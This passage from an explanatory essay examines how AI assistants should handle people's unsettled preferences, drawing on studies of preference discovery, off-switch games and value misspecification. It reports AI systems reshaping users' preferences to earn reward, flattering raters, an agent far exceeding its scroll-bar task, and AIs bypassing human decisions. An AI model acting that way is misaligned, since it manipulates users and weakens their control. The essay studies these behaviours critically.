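The other tasks included travel plans and parts of websites. The DiscoverLLM model in that column was trained only on stories. With Qwen, the best of the trained versions raised the score for stories from 39.0 to 45.2 and for news articles from 41.3 to 48.2. With Llama, DiscoverLLM gained nothing on news articles. Kim and colleagues think this is because it varied conventions that every news article has to follow, and users needed those in place before they could discover anything else.

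These are modest improvements on a hard task. Even with the best models, the final pieces met fewer than 40% of the most specific wishes.

### Why the models that asked did worse

Kim and colleagues instructed Llama and Qwen to help simulated users discover what they wanted. The instructions made Llama worse at stories, articles and drawings, but they helped Qwen or made no difference. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions, which the users couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. Kim and colleagues also attribute CollabLLM's low scores to clarifying questions, since its training had mainly taught it to ask them.

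That result follows partly from the design. The researchers set a rule that simulated users couldn't answer open questions about wishes they hadn't yet discovered, whereas the people Li and colleagues interviewed had no trouble answering open questions about articles. Both findings can be right, because the simulated users lacked the preferences in question and the interviewees mostly had them. Kim and colleagues also changed the simulator in four ways, for instance by using other companies' models to play the user, and DiscoverLLM stayed 6% to 9% ahead. But they kept the rule about what users could say in all of these tests.

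An assistant can also spend too many turns offering options or asking questions. One early version of the trained Qwen model did so three turns in a row in 43% of the sequences that the researchers examined. In story tasks, it helped users discover slightly fewer wishes than ordinary Qwen, which almost always revised a single draft. The best version combined drafts with options and questions. When a user asked for a story about a fugitive who turns out to be the head of the company, a DiscoverLLM model wrote a draft and, when the user seemed vaguely unhappy with the setting, offered three alternatives. The user discovered a wish for a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology, and the next draft used both. Drafts help because someone who has just decided that a poem should be about a cat needs to read one before discovering what the cat should be doing.

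Learning to show options didn't make the model worse with users who already had a goal. Kim and colleagues tested it with CollabLLM's type of simulated user, who has a complete article in mind. DiscoverLLM's documents matched the intended article more closely than those of CollabLLM or the ordinary model.

### Seventy-five people with something to write

Most of these results come from language models playing users, so the study with real people is important. Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people online to write a story, poem or personal essay with an assistant, over at least eight turns. Each person used ordinary Qwen, Qwen with instructions to help them discover what they wanted, or DiscoverLLM. 84% of people using DiscoverLLM rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for ordinary Qwen and 72% for the instructed version. If the groups were equal in size, with 25 people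 each, the difference between DiscoverLLM and ordinary Qwen is one person.

People were also more satisfied with DiscoverLLM by the third turn, and they spent no longer with it. Some said it seemed to anticipate what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that it had deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust. The study supports the claim that people like working this way at least as much as with an ordinary model. It doesn't measure whether they discovered more of what they wanted, because nobody knew what was in their trees or whether they had any.

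The simulated users never withdraw a wish. To check whether real people do, Kim and colleagues had a language model look for reversals in the 75 conversations, then read the ones it flagged. They confirmed four reversals, including one by a person who asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. The model may have missed others, and people who spend 15 minutes on a poem for a stranger have little reason to regret their choices. Ruth, by contrast, might turn on private purchases in March and turn them off in April.

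It is harder to check whether real people already have the wishes an assistant seems to uncover. In the simulator, an assistant can only uncover a wish that is already in the tree. A real assistant that shows the brother a moving paragraph about his father might create the wish to include it, and would be rewarded as if it had discovered that wish.

### Ask, show or build?

Suppose an assistant is writing the brother's speech and doesn't know what to say about his father. A speech based on its best guess is worth 6 to him, and one that handles his father in the right way is worth 10. Asking him a question subtracts 1 for his time and attention, and because he has never thought about the matter, the question has only a 0.2 chance of leading to the right speech. The assistant could instead show him three short sketches, one with a paragraph about his father, one with a single sentence about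 him and one that doesn't mention him. The sketches subtract 2 and have a 0.9 chance of leading to the right speech. If either approach fails, the assistant writes the speech based on its best guess.

build: 6

ask: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 5.8

show: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 2 = 7.6

Showing is the best option, and asking is slightly worse than building without asking. If *p* is the chance that the question succeeds, asking is worth 5 + 4*p*. Asking is better than building when *p* is above 0.25, and better than showing when *p* is above 0.65. In the case of the sister's first marriage, *p* is well above 0.65, because the brother knows his answer and only needs a reminder.

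The next table keeps the same values and costs and changes only the chances of success, which are invented.

| Decision | Chance that a question works | Chance that sketches work | Build | Ask | Show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to mention the first marriage | 0.95 | 0.3 | 6 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| How to treat the father | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Whether Ruth and Tom see each other's purchases | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

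Building is the best option in the last row because Ruth can't tell from a sketch how she will feel after a month of using the app. The agent should build its best guess and make it easy to reverse, so that she can find out by using it.

An assistant could also ask first and show sketches only if the question fails. If the question works 20% of the time, this is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7.6 − 1 = 7.08, which is less than the 7.6 from going straight to the sketches. Asking first becomes better once the question has more than about a 42% chance of working. Questions are therefore worth trying more often when the assistant has something to show if they fail.

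The assistant has to estimate these chances, and people's answers can mislead it. The brother may well say "yes, briefly" without having a view. If he gives some answer 90% of the time and the assistant counts every answer as a success, it will value the question at 8.6 and prefer it to the sketches. The question is still worth at most 5.8, and possibly less, because an answer he made up on the spot could lead to a worse speech than the assistant's guess would. A developer who measures only how often people respond would make the same mistake.

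### How often coding agents stop to ask

The best public figures on how often an AI asks its users questions in everyday use come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks became more complex it asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does before it next stops, and experienced users in about 9%. Cosmic, a software vendor, says in a blog post that on the most complex goals Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, but Anthropic's text gives neither figure.

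Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and most of the rest were for test results, passwords or permission. Offering two approaches is similar to showing options, but Ruth would not understand a choice between two ways of storing data, and reading a description of two screens is not the same as seeing them. Users interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and to change their requirements in only 5%.

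Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so a high rate of asking doesn't show that the questions were good.

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, agents rarely asked for clarification, although about 69% of that data also came from Claude Code. The accounts may not conflict, because an agent could ask more often than people interrupt it and still finish most turns without a question. Users interrupted in only 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's output far more often. Much of the correcting therefore seems to happen once the agent has produced something people can see.

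### What questions cost

The calculation set the brother's burden from a question at 1, but the burden depends on how many questions there are. If an agent asked Ruth about all twelve undecided points in her app before building anything, she might give up or type whatever would end the questions. Some people who used the instructed version of Qwen in Kim and colleagues' study said that it wasted time before starting the task. Blair and colleagues' participants spent an average of 16 minutes in a conversation about one word, "respect".

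The benefit of a question also depends on how much is at stake. If the right speech were worth 7 instead of 10, asking about the father would be worth 5.2 and showing sketches 4.9, so the assistant should write the speech straight away. An agent should therefore guess at small matters that are easy to change, such as the colour of a button in Ruth's app, and ask only about larger ones, such as whether the app must run on two kinds of phone.

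Poor questions add to the effort people must make. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the open model Mixtral, it asked one person who liked post-apocalyptic fiction about that genre for more than ten turns. The person asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. Yes-or-no questions and examples to judge were among the least demanding methods in that study, which suggests that an agent should offer people something to accept or reject where it can.

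### Waiting longer to see anything

The longer an agent works without stopping, the later a person can react to what it does. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Using data up to September 2026, Baumann and colleagues put the same measure at almost an hour.

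The amount of work between one instruction and the next matters as much as the time. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, each instruction led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or changing some code, and sometimes to more than 100. The average rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. People who leave those decisions to the agent may have the least settled wishes. If so, they would wait through more of its work before finding out what it had assumed. However, novices' instructions each led to only about five actions, compared with about 12 for experts, so inexperience alone doesn't lead to long waits.

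Suppose an agent takes an hour to build Ruth's app. In the fifth minute it decides that she and Tom will see each other's purchases, and it builds the warnings, the monthly summary and the search page on that basis. If it shows her a rough spending screen straight away, with a present from the jeweller in the list, and she changes her mind, it loses only five minutes' work. If she first sees the screen when the app is finished, changing her mind could mean rebuilding most of it. She may also be less likely to change her mind by then, since Kim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to move away from an AI's polished first version. The agent would do better to start by showing her the decisions that other parts depend on, and to leave the wording of the warnings until the end.

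A faster agent can also show Ruth and Tom things sooner, but they will need as long as before to try them out.

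## When does helping people form a preference become manipulating it?

An AI system can please Ruth by building the app she wants, or by changing what she wants to match the app it has already built. Suppose it has built the spending app so that she and Tom see each other's purchases, and rebuilding it would take an hour. The AI remarks that couples who share everything argue less about money. Ruth, who had no view, comes to agree and gives the app nine out of ten. If the AI had praised privacy instead, she might have given nine to an app that kept purchases private. A reward based on her rating would be the same whether the AI met a wish she already had or gave her that wish itself.

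If Ruth had held a firm view, she could have noticed that the AI was arguing against it. The AI doesn't need to intend any of this, because training strengthens whatever has earned high ratings before, and remarks about openness may have done so. The problem couldn't arise for Kim and colleagues' simulated users, who had all their wishes in advance. With real people, a developer needs some way to tell whether an assistant is helping someone form a view or bypassing their judgement.

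### Rewards that change with the AI's actions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built this possibility into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In the usual model, a system's actions change the state of the world, *s*, and one fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action *a* can change both:

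P(next *s*, next θ | *s*, θ, *a*)

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score high under one θ and low under another. The model doesn't specify which score the AI should try to raise.

In one example, a person and a robot play a cooking game in which every soup needs three onions and one plate. At first the person enjoys only delivering plates, but doing a job makes them enjoy it more. A robot rewarded for the person's enjoyment at each moment has a reason to change this preference without speaking, by standing in front of the plates until the person gives up and carries onions. Once the person likes carrying onions, the robot can earn more reward, because each soup needs three times as many onions as plates.

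### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare several standards using the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the theories makes him a believer, and being left alone returns him to his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. As a believer, he scores being left alone at −100 and seeing the theories at 100. If each choice lasts a day and Bob starts with his ordinary views, his scores over three days add up as follows.

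| Whose preferences do the scoring | Leave Bob alone | Show him theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Current: Bob as he is on each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final: Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Unassisted: Bob as he would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 |

An AI that follows the current standard will accept one terrible day to make Bob easy to please, even though it seems fair to let the person living through each day judge that day. Over *n* days, converting him scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1) and leaving him alone scores 10*n*, so converting him scores higher from the third day. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change a person's mind if the person's average score would be higher in the long run after the change.

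Making the AI plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so an AI that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

The final standard relies on hindsight, which is often wiser, but here the AI can shape the preferences Bob will have when he looks back. Converting Bob is worthwhile for the AI even if it has only one day, because once converted, he will score that day at 100.

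The initial standard protects Bob only if he starts with his ordinary views. If he is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he loses his belief. The standard can also push people into lives they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. An AI serving his initial ambition would press him to become a poet and then keep him writing, even though he would by then score every day −10.

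The unassisted standard allows people to change in their own way. But under it the AI would still push the would-be poet into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. The standard also does not reward the AI for improving on what would have happened anyway, which is a strange rule for a tutor or a therapist.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, that every state of mind the person could reach must judge the AI's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob from conversion, since his ordinary self would object. But it often rules out everything except doing nothing. For example, some version of Ruth might dislike any arrangement for private purchases so much that she would rather have no app.

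A developer who ignores these questions still adopts a standard through the choice of training method. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, which relies on some simplifying assumptions, recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to the current standard. Training on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the final standard, because each answer has already affected the person who rates it. Carroll and colleagues see flattery by chatbots as one result. Fitting a reward model once and then training on it for a long time can resemble the initial standard.

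### The same numbers with a different story

Now suppose that Diana is on the sofa, tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. After exercising, she has more energy and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Carroll and colleagues chose these numbers to match Bob's exactly.

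Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, and the current and final standards both recommend it. The initial and unassisted standards would leave her on the sofa, just as they would leave Bob in peace. So each of the four standards gives the answer most people want in only one of the two cases. Carroll and colleagues add that Diana may be entitled to her evening on the sofa, in which case nudging her is paternalistic. But anyone who thinks that Diana should be nudged and Bob left in peace can't justify both judgments by the scores alone.

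An obvious objection is that the scores leave out important facts. Bob has come to believe falsehoods, while Diana has probably learned something true about how she feels after a run. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts for a system that must handle hobbies, holidays and politics as well as exercise.

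### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to add some of the missing facts. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that developers should govern how preferences change as well as whether the AI satisfies them. In their mathematical sketch, the AI maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by methods that stay within five limits:

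- **Coherence:** the AI shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of who they are and deeper values against one another.
- **Endorsement:** at the end, the person shouldn't look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Accuracy:** the AI shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference.
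- **Open options:** the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve their ability to choose later.

These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Feeding Bob false theories breaks the accuracy limit, but nudging Diana to exercise doesn't, and the nudge may bring her actions closer to her values.

To bound influence, Kanwal and Tran add up the gap over time between the person's preferences with the AI and under the baseline, and require the total to stay within a budget. Suppose we could measure the brother's wish to mention his father on a scale from 0 to 10. Without the AI it would stay at 4, but after he reads the AI's first draft it rises to 6 and stays there. The gap is 2 every week, so a budget of 10 lasts five weeks. In the sixth week the AI breaks the limit, although the brother's wish hasn't changed since the first. Any lasting change will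 eventually exceed a fixed budget, even if it benefits the person. Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each step. They describe this as a limit on speed, but the formula limits the size of the gap, so a slow change can exceed the cap too.

The endorsement limit is the easiest to attack, because it relies on the judgment of the person the AI has already influenced. Bob the believer, for example, is delighted with how things turned out. The accuracy limit rules out his case, but not an AI that gave the brother a moving and entirely truthful paragraph about his father. The bounded influence limit might, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or the budget. The AI's influence on the brother may look large compared with a speech he wrote alone, but small compared with one he wrote with help from an opinionated aunt, so two people could accept all five limits and still disagree about whether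 the AI had manipulated him.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are value judgements, and they want developers to make them explicitly. They also accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The limits they propose are useful questions for a designer to ask, but they are far from a test that a developer could run, because nobody can observe the brother's preferences directly, let alone the ones he would have had without the AI.

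### How far do suggestions move people?

Two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, measured some of this influence. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. As they typed, some saw AI suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Other participants read the same arguments as a list before writing, which shifted their opinions less.

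In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after the researchers had recorded their opinions. People who wrote with the AI's slanted suggestions again moved towards its side, while people who wrote unaided did not. Most of those who saw the suggestions thought they were balanced and denied being influenced by them. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither helped, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

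A different kind of warning seems to work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an economic question. It was less persuasive when the researchers had told people that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. People may find it easier to resist open argument than a phrase the AI suggests in the middle of their own sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. Suggestions drew writers' attention to a particular way of framing the subject, and when writers reworked the AI's text to sound like themselves, its framing became part of their own reasoning. By the paper's own account, this evidence isn't strictly causal.

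AI can also sway people's judgements of what they see. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Their own judgements also became more biased.

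The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects. According to Dolan, it remains unclear whether the new opinions last for weeks or months, or whether repeated exposure strengthens them. A view on fracking also differs from a taste in speeches. Participants in the second experiment had been able to state an opinion weeks earlier, and their opinions still changed. The brother has no earlier answer about his father, which might make him easier to influence, though these experiments didn't test that.

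### Judging an assistant that shows one draft

Suppose the assistant writes the brother a single draft, with a moving paragraph about his father. The assistant tells no lies and doesn't urge him to keep the paragraph. He likes it and keeps it.

A common test of influence is whether the person would endorse it if they knew about it. Here that depends on why the assistant wrote the paragraph. If it did so because the brother had mentioned his father in his request, he would probably be content. He might feel used if he learned that training had favoured such paragraphs because people give high ratings to anything that makes them cry. It also matters when he finds out. In the autocomplete experiment, telling people afterwards did not undo the shift, so the brother may keep liking the paragraph even if he objects to how he came to like it. It would be more revealing to ask him beforehand whether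 he wants one draft or several, and to explain that the first may sway him.

Another test is whether the other options stayed visible, and the single draft fails it. The brother could ask for a version without his father, but many people don't ask. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and an AI wrote paragraphs for them. The researchers asked them to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Many paragraphs may already have been accurate. But some people had given the AI only a numerical rating, and they also left most of the paragraphs unchanged, even though the AI had to supply the reasons itself.

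The assistant could pass this test by adding one line under the draft: "I've included your father. Would you like to see a version without him?" It can't do this for every word, so it should save such offers for choices that matter and that the person may not have considered. Showing options doesn't guarantee a fair choice either, since an assistant could put its favourite beside two clumsy alternatives.

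The brother could also put the draft away for a week and see whether he still wants the paragraph, which would help show whether he liked it only because of a passing mood. But if he rereads only the same draft, he is reflecting on the one option the assistant gave him, and a preference can last without being his own in any useful sense. For example, people who accepted a swapped photograph as their choice tended to choose that face again later. Bob could also reflect for a week and come back more convinced. The test works better if the brother reads both versions and imagines his mother hearing each.

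A developer can learn more by comparing many users than the brother can by examining his own choice. Suppose half the users first see a draft that mentions a dead parent, and the other half first see one that doesn't. Everyone then sees both versions and decides a week later whether to keep the mention. If 70% of the first group keep it and only 45% of the second do, the order of the drafts determined the choice of at least a quarter of users. This would show that reflection hadn't removed the first draft's influence, though not which choice was right for any of them.

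### The reply that no advice is neutral

A developer might answer that an assistant has to show something first. Leaving the father out of the draft would influence the brother too, and so would asking whether to include him, because the question brings the father to mind. The brother's aunt would influence him just as much. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. They also note that schools and public health campaigns shape people's preferences on purpose, often with good reason.

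This reply does show that the assistant isn't at fault merely because the brother would have wanted a different speech if he had seen a different first draft. He asked for help, and anyone who forms a preference by looking at examples will be influenced by them, so a standard that forbade all influence would be impossible to meet.

Some influence on him is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify any particular way of influencing him. The assistant didn't have to hide the alternatives, and the developer didn't have to train it on ratings that reward making people cry. Similarly, if Ruth's AI praises openness because a rebuild would take an hour, that isn't justified just because praising privacy would also influence her. It could instead tell her that the app currently shows everything, that changing this would take an hour, and that couples differ.

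The comparison with the aunt also has limits, because she influences only one speech and the brother knows her well enough to allow for her opinions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that one biased model, used by large numbers of people, could shift a population's view of a policy. A small bias in a popular assistant's first drafts could likewise lead thousands of people to mention a dead father in a wedding speech, and each would think the idea was his own. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence. By that rule, the aunt can simply give her opinion, but a developer whose assistant writes thousands of speeches should run the test with two first drafts.

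## What should a much more capable AI do while people's wishes are unsettled?

A developer can compare two first drafts across thousands of wedding speeches because the stakes are low and the task recurs. A much more capable AI might manage a family's money or run a company's research for months on one instruction, and a wrong guess about what people wanted would be harder to undo. Some researchers think this danger is shrinking because language models now understand what people mean far better than anyone expected, while others reply that understanding was never the main difficulty.

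### The mother in the burning building

The disagreement goes back to a parable in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Someone in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so the owner holds up a photograph of the mother and sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

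The wish left out almost everything that mattered to the owner, who wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and would rather not lose the family dog either. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, especially for wishes with longer or wider effects than a rescue. He concludes that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the values behind it.

Most of the values missing from the wish are preferences the person already has but didn't state, such as wanting their mother alive. But Yudkowsky also asks whether it would be right to give up a convicted murderer's life for hers, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Many people have no view on these questions until somebody asks. He assumes that a finite description could cover every judgement a person would make. The experiments on constructed preferences complicate this assumption, because someone's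 answer about the fugue might depend on whether they had just heard the question about the murderer. Several complete descriptions could then fit the same person's judgements, and nothing about the person would show which was right.

### Does a model that understands people solve the problem?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened the old worry that people would fail to tell an AI everything they care about. His argument was aimed at Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Soares had illustrated the problem with Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and floods the room because his instruction left out the other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to make that kind of mistake, because GPT-4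 generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He thought developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

According to Barnett, MIRI replies that its researchers doubted that anyone could make an AI care about human values, but never doubted that an AI could understand them. He quotes a MIRI research agenda that compares the problem to evolution. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they use contraception anyway. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a note he added to his parable in May 2024. He wrote that the parable was about how complicated human values are, which matters for what developers must get a superintelligence to want, and not about what a superintelligence could predict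 or understand.

Readers had some reason to take the parable the other way. The web page *Value is complex and fragile* retells it, compares advanced AI to the Outcome Pump, and claims a mind that did not evolve with us would lack our common sense.

Barnett accepts that GPT-4 may not care about human values. He claims that MIRI's researchers had described two difficulties, writing down what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looks easier. He seems to be right about that for requests like filling a cauldron. A capable AI could still understand a request perfectly and do something else.

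Unformed preferences raise a different difficulty, which would remain even if an AI understood people and cared about them. An AI that understood the brother completely would know that he has no view about mentioning his father. It might predict that he would keep his father in if the first draft he saw mentioned him, and leave him out if it didn't. Understanding the brother better would make both predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't help the AI choose which draft to show him first.

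### Measuring how often an AI behaves like a genie

Current systems still do things their users didn't intend. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. When he came back, it had found the bug, but it had also opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server to collect measurements. Schneier and Raghavan worry about an AI showing the same initiative in a task where shortcuts hurt people.

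One proposal is to measure the gap between what someone asks an AI to do and what it does. The measure would cover two kinds of failure. An AI can read a request in a way nobody intended, for instance by changing someone's phone number when they asked it to deal with spam calls. Or it can do what the person wanted but harm other people, for instance by posing as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket. The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

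To test this, Schneier and Raghavan would put an AI in a walled-off copy of a real system, give it tasks that contain a tempting shortcut, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model inside different software, since the surrounding program controls which tools it can use and how freely. An AI that stalled or asked the user too many questions would not score well. They report no results yet, so it isn't known how today's systems would do.

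A reasonable person knows that "get me a ticket" doesn't mean "crowd out the other fans". But reasonable people disagree about whether partners should see each other's spending, so the reasonable-person standard can't settle how an AI should read Ruth's request for a spending app. A good benchmark would need some tasks in which the right response is to leave a question open, and judges who can recognise them.

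### Letting the person decide

The obvious safeguard is for the AI to announce its plan and let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), asked when an AI that wants the best for someone would have a reason to allow this. The AI in their model has three choices:

1. It can act, which is worth *U* to the person. The AI is unsure what *U* is, and it may be negative.
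2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell the person its plan and wait. The person then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A person who knows *U* will let the AI go ahead only when *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, which gives an inequality:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over everything the AI thinks possible. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is never worse, and it is better whenever the AI thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

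Suppose an AI could move Ruth's savings to an account that pays more interest but locks the money away for a year. It estimates a 60% chance that the move is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Moving the money without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for Ruth to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she knows whether she will need the money and will refuse if she does.

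People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If Ruth makes the right decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × *q* − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4

This is more than the 2 from acting only if *q* is above 0.6.

Now suppose the AI wants to let Ruth and Tom see each other's purchases, and it gives the same odds that this will turn out well. Ruth has no view yet. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, *q* is 0.5 and waiting is worth only 1, so the AI does better by going ahead without her. Making the AI less certain wouldn't necessarily change this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, when the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

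advantage of waiting = σ² × (how much the person's approval rises with *U*) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the AI)

If Ruth's answer has nothing to do with *U*, the first term is zero however uncertain the AI is, so the AI has no reason to wait and consult her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the AI holds and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

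Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), study people who are unsure in other ways. One person can't distinguish two risotto recipes because she likes them almost equally. If the AI knows how much she likes each, asking her is never worthwhile, but little is lost by not asking. Another person judges options on several competing scales, as the brother might judge a speech by how funny and how moving it is. The AI can rank two options only if one is better on every scale, and otherwise the model doesn't determine which to choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect that the AI would defer more often in this case, because several scales are harder to estimate than one. In their 1,000 simulations of an AI learning someone's tastes from 30 noisy choices, a version that kept only its best estimate of those tastes never deferred.

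An AI may also have a reason to act alone when it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone wants to delete some files. The AI knows whether its code was written for old or new computers, but only the person knows which kind they have. All four combinations of code and computer are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

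| The person's computer | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, someone with an old computer should refuse, since running the code on it is worth −1 on average, and someone with a new one should agree. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore takes some decisions away from the person, even though they are perfectly rational and know exactly what they want.

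An AI that can pass on everything it knows can safely leave the decision to the person. Passing on everything is easy when the AI knows one fact about some code, but it may be impossible when the AI has read ten thousand documents. Garber and colleagues prove that partly closing the gap between what the two know, by giving the person more information or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often.

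All these games last a single round, so they leave out the possibility that Ruth might form a view if she had a few weeks, which is an important reason to wait. They also measure only how well things turn out for her. She and Tom may have a right to decide how they live even if their decision is no better than a coin toss, and a developer who believes this has to add that right separately.

### Filling gaps as a court would

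*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) argues that gaps in a reward are as routine and unavoidable as gaps in a contract. Its example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't cover a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten, but the buyer and seller didn't intend delivery after a hurricane or payment for rotten peas. Law and custom supply the missing terms, and the paper argues that researchers should work out how an AI could fill gaps in its reward from the same shared norms.

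They also list the reasons people leave gaps in contracts. Often nobody thought of the problem, or writing down every possibility would have taken too long. But people sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, and they plan to renegotiate or let a court settle the point then. A deliberate gap is a good model for an unformed preference. Ruth and Tom could tell the AI that they haven't decided about privacy and will come back to it after two months, and the AI would treat the gap as part of the agreement rather than an oversight to correct.

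Shared norms could settle some cases in the meantime. People generally keep presents secret until the birthday, so the AI could hide the payment to the jeweller without knowing what the couple think about privacy in general. Norms help much less with that general question, because some couples share everything and others would hate to.

Different AI systems may also fill the same gap differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that models with no guidance on interpretation adopt different default readings of ambiguous rules. One rule could even justify paternalistic action to protect humanity that leaves individual users somewhat worse off in the short term. The paper simulates a range of reasonable interpreters by giving a judge model 12 interpretive strategies. It suggests limiting which interpretations count as reasonable, much as established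 principles for reading statutes limit judges.

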